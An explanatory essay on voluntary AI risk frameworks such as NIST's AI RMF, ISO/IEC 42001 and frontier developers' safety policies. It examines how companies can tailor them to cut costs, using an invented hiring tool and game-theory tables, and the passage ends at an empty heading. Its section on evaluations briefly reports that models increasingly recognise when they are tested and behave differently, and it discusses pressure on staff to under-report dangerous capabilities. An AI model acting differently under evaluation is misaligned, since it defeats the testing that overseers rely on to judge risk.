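# Voluntary AI risk management frameworks and how companies can tailor them to commercial aims

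## What are voluntary AI risk management frameworks, and what does it mean to tailor one?

A voluntary AI risk management framework is a published procedure for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems, which a company is free to adopt, adapt or drop. Public agencies and standards bodies write some of these frameworks for organisations of every kind, and the companies that build the most capable AI models write others for themselves. Tailoring a framework can avoid wasted effort, since a hospital and a video-game studio run different risks and don't need the same steps. But a company can also tailor a framework until it requires little that the company did not already want to do. People disagree about how often companies do this and whether an outsider could tell.

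### The steps of risk management

Risk management is much older than AI. An organisation identifies what could go wrong, assesses how likely and how bad each possibility is, treats the risks that matter (by reducing, avoiding or knowingly accepting them) and monitors whether the treatment works. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. Staff list the ways it could hurt a customer, with wrong advice about doses at the top. They ask it 500 questions about medicines and find four dangerous answers. They then have it pass every question about doses to a pharmacist. After the launch, someone reads a sample of the conversations each week, because customers ask things that no tester thought of.

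The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 independent experts helped guide, divides the work in much the same way for general-purpose AI. It adds governance, meaning the rules about who in the organisation is responsible for a risk and who gets to decide.

None of these steps determines how much risk is too much, such as whether four dangerous answers in 500 would have been acceptable without the pharmacist. An organisation's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it decides to accept, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies often set theirs implicitly, through everyday policy and practice. They also found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before a release. In the example, the pharmacy chain decides how many errors are tolerable and also pays the pharmacists.

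### Three families of framework

The broadest frameworks come from public and standards bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed NIST to develop the framework, which took 18 months and drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. Its core has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and it is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. NIST does not inspect or certify organisations that adopt it. Companies can, however, pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. This standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through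 which it runs its AI. Certification applies to that system and does not establish that a particular product is safe.

Frontier safety frameworks are narrower. They deal with severe risks from "frontier" models, the most capable of the day: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve as of December 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA had each published one by then, as had smaller developers such as Cohere, Magic, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

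Here the same company writes the framework, adopts it and does most of the checking. All twelve documents provide for some accountability, such as board or third-party oversight, but Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance remained limited. Most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce, and no standardised external audit existed.

Government-brokered pledges are the shortest of these documents. A government and a group of companies agree on a list of promises, and the companies' leaders sign it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for safety before release, among other things. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. The twelve frameworks on METR's list all come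 from those twenty signatories, so a pledge can lead to a longer document, though eight of the twenty had not published one by the end of 2025. In September 2026 six companies signed another White House pledge, on internal controls and audits, but the government announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Outside researchers have largely been the ones to check whether signatories keep such promises.

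California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's optional Code of Practice offers companies a way to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. A framework can therefore be only partly voluntary, since a law may require a company to have one and follow it but let the company decide much of the content.

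### How a frontier safety framework works

Frontier safety frameworks rest on conditional promises, which people in the field call if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will take certain measures before going further. These commitments involve four steps: a threshold, an evaluation, a safeguard and a decision. OpenAI's treatment of biological and chemical weapons in the second version of its Preparedness Framework illustrates these steps.

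A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. OpenAI set two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can, when connected to the right equipment, complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.

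Developers evaluate a model to find out which side of the threshold it falls on. They put expert-written questions to the model and compare its answers with those of specialists. They also run uplift trials, which compare the results of novices who attempt a task with and without the model's help. Testers who fail to draw out everything a model can do will underestimate it and may pass a dangerous model. For this reason, seven of the twelve developers on METR's list committed to testing for a model's full capability. Such testing has become harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, as Bengio and colleagues report.

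The next part of a framework is its safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy them and run the model without restriction. Others govern use through filters on inputs and outputs, customer vetting, and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development for a model that reaches "High", and safeguards against misuse before deployment. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

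Finally, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and then release the model, delay it or stop work. Meta, for instance, wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model until the required safeguards are in place. It differs from a pause that managers simply choose, which needs no framework and which they can reverse when they like. For example, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. With a pause commitment, the company is supposed to decide in advance, when no finished model is waiting to go on sale.

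The frameworks have changed how some models are launched. In 2025, several developers each released a new model with the heavier safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

Applying the four steps usually requires judgement. Bengio and colleagues point out that frontier safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's staff must decide what help is "meaningful" and when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Meta tied its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which leaves room to argue that a dangerous model falls below the threshold because other tools would serve an attacker equally well. Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, reasonably arguing that these risks are not yet well understood. xAI and Magic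 relied instead on benchmark scores, which measure test performance precisely but may be a poor guide to the danger.

### Tailoring, and when it is self-serving

Tailoring means choosing, interpreting or rewriting parts of a framework to fit one company's situation. Companies start tailoring a general framework as soon as they adopt it, and they are invited to do so. "Framework users may apply these functions as best suits their needs," NIST (2023) wrote in its framework. The agency also encourages organisations to draw up profiles, which are versions of the framework for one use, sector or organisation. A frontier developer writes its own framework, so it tailors when staff draft a threshold, interpret an ambiguous test result or revise the document. Even the White House pledge of 2026, which Mascellino (2026) describes as two pages long, needs some tailoring, because each company has to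 decide who counts as an independent auditor.

Much tailoring is sensible. A corner pharmacy whose chatbot gives only opening hours and directions can drop the test's 500 questions about medicines without leaving any customer worse off, because the risk they are meant to find is absent. This follows NIST's principle that the approach should depend on the context and the severity of the potential harm, with the most thorough process reserved for risks of serious injury or death. Tailoring to real differences in risk can also add to a company's duties. A chatbot for chemotherapy patients, for example, would need to be tested with many more than 500 questions.

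Tailoring is self-serving when a company reduces what it must do because doing less is cheaper or more profitable. The pharmacy chain, whose chatbot does receive questions about doses, would be doing this if it also removed the test after a manager worked out what it would cost to keep pharmacists on call. Its customers would face the same risk as before with less protection. The change would be self-serving because of its motive, not just because it saved money, since the corner pharmacy saved money too. One way to judge the motive is to ask whether the company would have made the same change if it had been expensive. Self-serving tailoring doesn't require anyone to lie, because a team with a launch date can sincerely convince itself of the interpretation of a test result that lets the launch go ahead.

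Yet the two pharmacies could file the same sentence: "Medication-safety testing: not applicable, given the intended use of the system." That record gives the conclusion but leaves out what customers type into the chatbot and what the manager calculated. Those facts would distinguish the two cases, but they stay inside the company. The wording of the framework will not always help either, because NIST allows organisations to apply the functions according to their "resources and capabilities" as well as their risks. A small firm that says it lacks staff may be telling the truth, but a large firm can give the same reason.

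The reason for a change is harder to judge with frontier models. A developer might raise a threshold because a year of testing showed that the old one caught harmless models, or because a model due for launch next month was about to cross it. The amended text would be the same in both cases. All twelve developers on METR's list provided for updates to their frameworks, which is hard to avoid while testing methods keep changing. Anthropic, which says that the governance of these risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", posts successive versions of its policy with the changes marked, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The marked copies show which words changed, but to learn why, readers have to trust the company's explanation or look for other evidence, such as the timing.

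### What counts as an ethical commitment

Tailoring a framework can betray an ethical commitment only if the company made one. Here, an ethical commitment means a stated duty to people outside the firm that holds even when it costs the firm money. The duty must be stated because nobody can hold a company to intentions it never published. The people outside the firm include those who never bought anything from it, such as the possible victims of an attack that a model made easier. A guarantee of reliable service to paying customers doesn't count as an ethical commitment, because it is an ordinary term of business.

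The condition about cost is the most important one, and it rules out more than one might expect. Protecting a model's weights from thieves serves the public, but the weights are also among the most valuable things a developer owns, so it would guard them anyway. In METR's count, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered the security of weights, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. This is suggestive at most, because the gaps are small and some have innocent explanations. Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, built their documents more around the risks of particular uses than around catastrophe. Still, a promise to hold back a finished model differs in kind from a promise to secure the weights, because the company loses sales when it applies. Until it has applied to a model that the company wanted to sell, outsiders have little evidence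 of whether the company will keep it.

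## Where do the NIST and ISO frameworks leave the choice to the company?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) recommends that organisations safely stop building and using an AI system "until risks can be sufficiently managed" if it is already doing serious damage or could cause a catastrophe. This advice concerns "unacceptable" risk, but NIST does not set a risk tolerance. Outside the extreme cases, each organisation decides how much risk it will accept, and many smaller decisions depend on that choice.

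The core of the NIST framework is a list of 72 outcomes, divided among the four functions. Most describe a completed task, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". Two companies can both complete that task with very different tolerances. NIST also lets organisations choose from the list, and warns that the actions in it "do not constitute a checklist".

Suppose a retailer uses an AI tool to decide which job applications its recruiters will read. The tool passes 42% of the men who apply and 30% of the women.

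### The NIST framework, function by function

Govern covers policies, roles and culture. Here the retailer can make its most important decision, how much risk to tolerate, before anyone has looked at the tool. NIST asks organisations to match the amount of risk management to their risk tolerance, which it defines as their readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve their objectives. But in hiring, applicants bear much of the risk of pursuing the retailer's objectives. Managers also decide how often to review the risk management process and how much staff time to spend on an inventory of AI systems. If the inventory is incomplete, the retailer may never assess the hiring tool.

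NIST does put some limits on risk tolerance. It says organisations should follow existing laws and sector guidelines, and define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. NIST doesn't say who judges whether a tolerance is reasonable.

Under Map, the retailer works out what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. How serious the risk appears depends largely on how staff describe the tool's scope. If they call it an aid to recruiters, who make the final decision, the risk looks modest. But if recruiters never open the applications the tool filters out, the tool is making the final decision for most applicants.

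Staff then list the possible harms. NIST says that individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet can all suffer harm, but it does not rank them. A lawsuit against the retailer and a lost interview both count as harms, and the retailer decides how to weigh them against each other. The retailer is supposed to estimate the likelihood and size of each impact it has identified, so it makes no estimate for harms its staff did not list.

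Other guidance can lead companies to give more weight to their own losses. Techopedia, a technology reference site, describes risk tolerance under the NIST framework as typically meaning how much financial and legal risk an organisation can accept. In October 2026 NIST published draft guidance on managing technology risks, including those from AI. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft helps organisations express these risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them with other business risks. This is a sensible way to get a technical problem onto a board's agenda, but a rejected applicant's loss would count only if it might lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, or if the company considers fair hiring part of its mission.

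Under Measure, the retailer chooses its own tests and pass marks. One outcome calls for staff to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it doesn't name a metric. The obvious metric is the women's pass rate divided by the men's, 30% to 42%, which is 0.71. Staff could instead compare rejection rates, which are 58% for men and 70% for women. Dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.83, which makes the same tool look much better. NIST warns that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements. Another outcome asks them to document any risk they will not or cannot measure, so a company can skip a measurement and still achieve that outcome by recording the omission.

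The retailer also has some choice over who checks the figures. NIST suggests internal experts who did not build the system, independent assessors, or both. It also suggests consulting affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company with a high risk tolerance therefore has less reason to consult the people most likely to object to that level of risk.

In the Manage function, the retailer decides whether to go ahead. NIST lets it respond to a serious risk by mitigating it, transferring it (by buying insurance, for example), avoiding it or accepting it. Priorities depend on a risk's impact and likelihood, but also on "available resources or methods", so a retailer with a tight budget can give a harm lower priority. The retailer should document the remaining risks for the system's buyers and end users. In hiring, however, the end user is the recruiter.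 NIST classes applicants separately as affected individuals, and the outcome on documenting remaining risks does not mention them, although under another outcome companies should tell affected communities about incidents and errors.

A company can gather all these choices into a profile. NIST gives a hiring profile as an example but prescribes no template. It suggests that organisations write a current profile of what they do now and a target profile of what they want to achieve, then work on the gaps between them. A company that sets a lower target will have fewer gaps to work on.

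### Two ways to document the same tool

Suppose 5,000 women apply to the invented retailer in a year. At the women's pass rate of 30%, recruiters read 1,500 of their applications. At the men's rate of 42%, they would read 2,100, which is 600 more. An engineer reports that closing this gap would cost $400,000.

If the retailer sets its tolerance at a ratio of 0.80, the tool's 0.71 falls short and the retailer must act. If it sets the tolerance at 0.70, the tool passes. The retailer can defend the lower number with a calculation. Its lawyers put the chance of a successful lawsuit at 2% and the cost of losing at $5 million, so the expected loss is $100,000. The repair costs four times that expected loss, so the retailer accepts the risk.

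This calculation leaves out what the women lose. If only legal losses count, the chance of a lawsuit would have to reach 8% before the repair paid for itself. But if the retailer also put a value on each woman's lost chance at a job, and the repair removed both the gap and the legal risk, any value above $500 per woman would justify it. Few people would think that a high price for a fair chance at a job. At $500 each, the 600 women's losses total $300,000, and the expected legal loss supplies the other $100,000 of the repair's cost.

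| Entry in the file | File that leads to a repair | File that accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harms counted | Women's lost chances and the company's legal loss | The company's legal loss |
| Tolerance for the ratio of pass rates | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Test result | 0.71, outside the tolerance | 0.71, within the tolerance |
| Response | Mitigate, at a cost of $400,000 | Accept, with an expected loss of $100,000 |
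| Women passed, out of 5,000 | 2,100 | 1,500 |

Both files record the tool's risks, a risk tolerance, a bias test and a reasoned response. Someone who checked only whether the company had documented each outcome would find no difference between them.

In the United States, the retailer would have a harder time defending 0.70 than this suggests. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact in hiring, and NIST tells organisations to follow existing guidelines of this kind. A company that ignored them would be using the framework badly. But many uses of AI have no such threshold. If the retailer used a similar tool to decide which customer complaints deserve a human reply, it would probably have to set its own tolerance, and NIST would not review the company's records in either case.

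### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate attests

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outsider can read the company's documentation. Nexurion's *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, a consultancy's guide to the two documents, presents the NIST framework as the method and the ISO standard as the source of certification.

A company that wants the certificate still makes several of the same decisions. First, it chooses which parts of the business and which AI activities its AI management system will cover. It must document this scope and consider what regulators, customers and other interested parties expect. The retailer could still seek a certificate for the team behind its customer-service chatbot and leave out recruitment. The certificate would state the scope, but a job applicant who read "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the company's website might not think to check it.

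Within the scope, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard supplies no numbers. The standard is stricter than the NIST framework about whose losses the company must examine. The company must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and consider the results in its risk assessment. If recruitment were in scope, the retailer could not base its whole analysis on the lawyers' $100,000. Its managers could still accept the risk after considering the effects on the 600 women, because the standard leaves approval of any remaining risk to the managers.

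The company also chooses its controls, which are specific measures such as checking the quality of training data. An annex to the standard lists 38. The company compares its own measures with the annex to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains why it included some and excluded others. It may exclude a control because its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. For example, the annex includes a way for outsiders to report harm that an AI system has done to them. The retailer might exclude this on the grounds that applicants never deal with the tool directly. A good auditor would question that reason, since applicants who can't see the tool most need somewhere to complain. But if the risk assessment had rated the harm to applicants as low, the exclusion would at least be consistent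 with it.

A certificate means that an auditor examined a sample of evidence and found that the management system, within its stated scope, met the requirements. The company has policies, responsible people, risk assessments and internal reviews, and it appears to use them. The certificate doesn't show that the hiring tool treats men and women equally, or that the company chose a defensible tolerance. If the retailer had set its tolerance at 0.80 and ignored a result of 0.71, the auditor could report a failure to follow its own process, but would have much less to object to if the tolerance had been 0.70. The audit therefore makes it harder for a company to break its own rules, but the company still writes most of them. A customer who wants to know the rules can ask for the Statement of Applicability, which companies don't have to publish.

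### Why NIST left so much open

NIST set out to write an "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" framework that any organisation in any sector could use, and that would work under different legal systems. It also wanted the framework to be economical with resources. NIST argues that an organisation that tries to eliminate every risk will waste effort it could have spent on the serious ones.

The best argument for flexibility is that, as NIST notes, experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk across different uses. A ratio of pass rates makes sense for a hiring tool but much less for a tumour detector, where the number of missed tumours matters far more. Any single number that NIST had imposed in 2023 would have been wrong for most of the framework's users. Goals can also conflict. For example, protecting people's privacy can make a system less accurate and so less fair to some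 of them. NIST says that an analysis can reveal such a conflict without settling it, since the answer depends on the values at stake.

Small companies are another reason to keep the frameworks flexible. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to score companies against the NIST framework and looked at earlier scoring systems, most of which came from large technology and consulting firms. Several of these assumed that a company writes a policy before putting it into practice, but small firms often do the reverse. One start-up worried that it would score badly because it had never written down the ethics procedures it already followed. Such a firm would have lost points for missing paperwork under a rigid framework designed around the habits of Microsoft or Salesforce.

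These arguments explain why NIST did not set tolerances, but they are much weaker reasons for letting a company keep its tolerance private. A retailer could choose 0.70 to suit its circumstances and still publish the number, the test result and the reason, so that outsiders could dispute the choice. NIST says that organisations should resolve trade-offs in a transparent and justifiable way. But it also says that transparency measures should take account of the resources they need and the protection of proprietary information, which gives a reluctant company two reasons to publish less.

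### Criticisms, and how well the texts answer them

Some of the sharpest criticism of the NIST framework was about the role of people who can be harmed by an AI system's mistakes even if they never use it. In a comment on the second draft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) objected that NIST gave affected communities only a "consultative" role and argued that they should be among the key decision-makers. It also asked NIST to give more guidance on whether to build a system at all and to address the competing incentives of profit-seeking organisations.

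The final text partly meets these demands. It asks organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI, and to make an initial decision about whether to proceed once they have mapped the risks. NIST concedes that use of the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives", but offers no remedy. The main complaint still stands, because the final version places affected communities in a separate audience that "informs the primary audience", and the primary audience makes the decisions. The retailer might therefore interview some of the women its tool had rejected, but they would get no vote on the tolerance.

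The ACLU also wanted people to be able to opt out of automated evaluation without penalty, correct false information and contest decisions. It said that an explanation of how a system works is a poor substitute, especially when the organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation. NIST includes an outcome under which end users and affected communities can report problems and appeal, but it is one of 72, and a company can leave it out.

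Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, made a broader argument in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), which covers the NIST framework along with proposed laws. She argues that risk regulation tends to start from the assumption that a technology will be used, and to focus on repairing it. It is poorly suited to harms that are hard to quantify or that people disagree about, such as injuries to dignity. Because it addresses harm across a whole population, it can also leave injured individuals without a remedy. The retailer's better file has this last weakness too. The company spends $400,000 and closes the gap for next year's applicants, but this year's 600 women don't have their applications reconsidered and probably never learn that anything went wrong.

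The framework is meant for organisations, and a defender could fairly say that NIST never intended it to replace anybody's legal rights. A woman who suspects discrimination can still sue, but she would first need to know that the AI tool existed and how it had treated other women, and the framework gives her no right to that information. Kaminski's point about assuming the technology will be used applies less to the final text, which does tell organisations to consider whether they need AI, but leaves the decision to the organisation that wants to use it.

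Another common complaint is that the framework is too general. Dotan and colleagues admire it but find that it gives little help in deciding what to improve first. They add that investors and consumers may struggle to use it to judge a company. NIST has responded mainly with more specific documents. It publishes a playbook of suggested actions, and the project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 plan for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water. These documents narrow the subject but leave the level of protection to the company using them. The generative AI profile, for example, proposes actions that fit an organisation's own "goals and priorities".

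Dotan and colleagues also warn of false assurance. At worst, they write, a company's risk management can become a "misleading veneer of trustworthy processes" that makes harmful practices look legitimate. NIST already addresses this in the framework, stating that the actions are not a checklist and that risk management should be continuous. Dotan and colleagues consider this a strength, because it encourages companies to keep improving after they have met some minimum. But it is of little use to an outsider who reads that a company "follows the NIST framework", because without a checklist there is no agreed point at which that statement becomes false.

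### How companies use the frameworks

There is little evidence that either framework changes what companies do. Dotan and colleagues cite figures from 2022 in which 76% of large companies reported making commitments on AI ethics, employing staff to work on it or publicly discussing it, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. In a separate McKinsey survey, the share of companies that said they were working to reduce bias rose from 13% in 2019 to 17% in 2022, despite the many guides and tools that had appeared in between.

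These numbers support the suspicion that firms adopt the cheap and visible parts of AI ethics first. They can't be used to judge whether the NIST framework helps, because they all predate its release in January 2023. They also depend on what companies chose to report, and some firms may do more than they disclose. The figures are most useful as a baseline for a later survey.

Measuring the effect would be difficult even with newer data. Dotan and colleagues propose a scoring system of 60 statements, grouped under nine topics, that covers all of NIST's outcomes. The statements describe actions that an evaluator can verify, such as regularly evaluating and documenting bias, and avoid vague claims such as "Our AI systems are fair", which makes the scores harder to fake. But the invented retailer could truthfully agree with the statement about bias whichever of its two files it had written. A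 study of the framework's effects would also have to record what happened to the applicants.

NIST wrote in 2023 that it would later evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure whether AI systems had become more trustworthy. It encouraged organisations to check for themselves whether the framework had improved their risk management. These checks are useful inside a company but involve the same conflict of interest as the rest of the process. Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would reveal how many organisations had passed an audit, but not whether their systems did less harm than those of similar firms that had not passed one.

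### The instruction to revise the NIST framework

Governments can also adapt a framework to their own aims. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to revise its framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction appears in a part of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) about protecting free speech, where the administration also argued that the AI systems the government buys should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

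Two of the three targets are missing from version 1.0, which contains neither the word "misinformation" nor the phrase "climate change", although it does include assessing the environmental impact of training a model. The third appears in a group of outcomes under Govern, in which companies give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and in another outcome on demographic diversity among the people who work out a system's context. NIST included these partly because it believed that varied teams notice more problems. At the retailer, a team with some women on it might have asked about the pass rates sooner.

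The revision's effect on the framework's material on bias is less clear. The instruction does not mention fairness or discrimination, so NIST could keep the outcome that calls for testing the hiring tool. It could also interpret the instruction broadly and cut or soften that outcome. If it did, companies could still run the test, but a manager who wanted to drop it would find that easier to justify.

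NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction, at least in public. In a March 2026 briefing to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks. In August 2026, the note at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), a web copy of the framework's opening pages, still described a revised version as "in progress". In November, Saxton (2026) still used the original 72 outcomes when he compared the framework with his own list of AI controls in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*.

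NIST has meanwhile drafted a profile on AI and cybersecurity, in addition to the plan for critical infrastructure. It built the profile around its older cybersecurity framework and held online working sessions on the draft in the spring of 2026. NIST now calls the document the *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The day after the order, NIST's main page on the subject used the new term, but NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

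The revised version will also be voluntary, so a company that values the outcomes on diversity can keep using version 1.0 or copy those outcomes into its own profile. Companies that never selected them won't need to change anything.

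## Why would a company bend a framework, and why might it not?

A company pays for its own safeguards, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A rival that skips the safeguards can spend the time and money on a better product. So even managers who would like every developer to be careful have a reason to be less careful themselves. A small example from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps show what could outweigh that reason.

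### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B have both published strict frameworks, and each must decide whether to keep its commitments or relax them. The payoffs below represent whatever the companies care about, such as revenue and market position, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B keeps | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A relaxes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

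If B keeps its commitments, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by relaxing them. If B relaxes, A gets 1 by keeping and 2 by relaxing. Relaxing gains A one point whatever B does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both companies relax and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept their commitments. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The people who would suffer from an accident also lose, but the table doesn't include their payoffs.

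An outside penalty can reverse the result. Suppose relaxing leads to fines or lost customers worth *p* points. If B keeps, A earns 3 by keeping and 4 − *p* by relaxing. If B relaxes, A earns 1 by keeping and 2 − *p* by relaxing. Keeping is better in both cases once *p* exceeds 1, so a modest penalty is enough if it is certain. But if outsiders notice only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 points, the full amount a company earns by relaxing while the other keeps.

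The rival can also impose the penalty. Suppose the companies play this game every quarter, and each promises to keep its commitments only while the other does. The threat is believable because a company whose rival has relaxed gets 2 points by relaxing too and only 1 by staying strict. But it works only if each company spots a breach quickly enough. Over three years, a company gets 36 points if both stay strict throughout. If it relaxes at the start and the rival notices after one quarter, it gets 4 points once and 2 points eleven times, for a total of 26. If the rival takes two years to notice, it gets 4 points eight times and 2 points four times, for a total of 40, which is more than it would get if both stayed strict.

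The arrangement also weakens if the companies can predict when the race will end. A company that knew which quarter was the last would relax its framework in that quarter, because its rival could no longer respond. A rival that foresaw this would relax its own framework sooner.

Developers can see when a competitor releases a model, but they have much more trouble seeing how thoroughly it tested the model or how well it guards the weights. They should therefore be more likely to keep mutual promises about releases than about testing and security.

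### Conditional cooperation or an escape route

A competitor clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Like the conditional promise in the game, it can give a rival a reason to stay strict. It can also let the company out of its own commitments when they become expensive.

One way to tell them apart is by their starting point. A company that wants to cooperate starts strict and relaxes only after a rival does. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, found that Anthropic reversed this order for its future safeguards in February 2026. It now starts lower and goes higher if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, though it still promises to maintain its existing protections whatever rivals do. Two companies that each wait for the other to be strict first can stay at 2 points indefinitely without either breaking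 a promise.

If a clause lets a company relax its safeguards only after a rival has done something that outsiders can verify, the rival knows what to avoid doing. If the company may relax them because it expects a rival to do something dangerous, it needs only its own forecast to justify the change. A cooperative clause would also let the company relax its safeguards only as far as the rival had, and would require it to restore them when the rival restored its own.

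Finally, a company can make its clause embarrassing to use. METR suggested this in 2023, when it proposed that developers write some flexibility into their frameworks. A developer that used this flexibility would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, has since lost confidence in this design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he would expect such an announcement to alarm nobody in the current political climate. If he is right, the announcement would do a company too little harm to deter it.

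The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worries that pointing to rivals will become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead. The excuse is hard to refute because it can be true for each company separately. If five developers all have dangerous models, each can say that its own adds little to the danger from the other four, and all five can proceed. Williams and Freund add that a company relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that its extra risk is small even when it isn't.

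Karnofsky doesn't accept that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the game, this would change B's payoffs. Suppose B gets 3 when both companies relax and only 2 when both keep their commitments, perhaps because a slower race would preserve A's lead. A's threat to relax then wouldn't deter B, because B prefers that both relax. No competitor clause could hold B to its commitments, so an outside penalty would be needed.

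Karnofsky doesn't name the companies he has in mind, so outsiders can't check his claim. But if it is correct, it supports regulation more than voluntary frameworks, and he agrees that the problem can't be left to the companies. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for stronger rules.

### Pressure on the test results

A company can also comply with its framework and still avoid the expensive requirements by concluding that its model hasn't crossed the threshold that triggers them. Karnofsky has described the pressure to do this from inside Anthropic.

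Anthropic's earlier framework had thresholds for advanced help with weapons and for the automation of AI research. According to Karnofsky, people generally took it to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model crossed them. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would do so within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he saw little public benefit to offset the damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

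His admission of pressure is fairly credible because it embarrasses his employer, although it also supported his case for changing the policy. His view that the pressure did no harm is weaker evidence because he was judging his own employer, and a reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at the web forum LessWrong pointed to his financial interest in the company.

The pressure can also affect how staff run the tests, by leading them to recheck only the results they don't want. Each extra run looks like scientific caution, but this selective checking makes them more likely to miss a danger. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each run of a test detects this 80% of the time. Staff who accept the first result will miss the danger 20% of the time. Now suppose they accept a reassuring result at once, but repeat the test twice after an alarming one in case it was an error.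 They declare that the model has crossed the threshold only if all three runs agree. If the runs err independently, the chance of three alarming results is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so staff now miss the danger about 49% of the time.

Anthropic has also made the opposite choice, opting for caution when the risk was unclear. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its model was low. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months of further work, including a randomised trial, had still not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high.

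The difference may exist because Anthropic could build the ASL-3 protections and keep selling its models, whereas the next level seemed to require a pause. If a framework attaches a consequence to a threshold that would seriously hurt the company's business, the company may be less likely to judge honestly whether its model has crossed it. Anthropic responded by removing the automatic consequence, and Karnofsky expects its risk reports to be more candid as a result. The company could instead have kept the consequence and let someone unaffected by it judge the tests.

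### Adopting a framework and changing little

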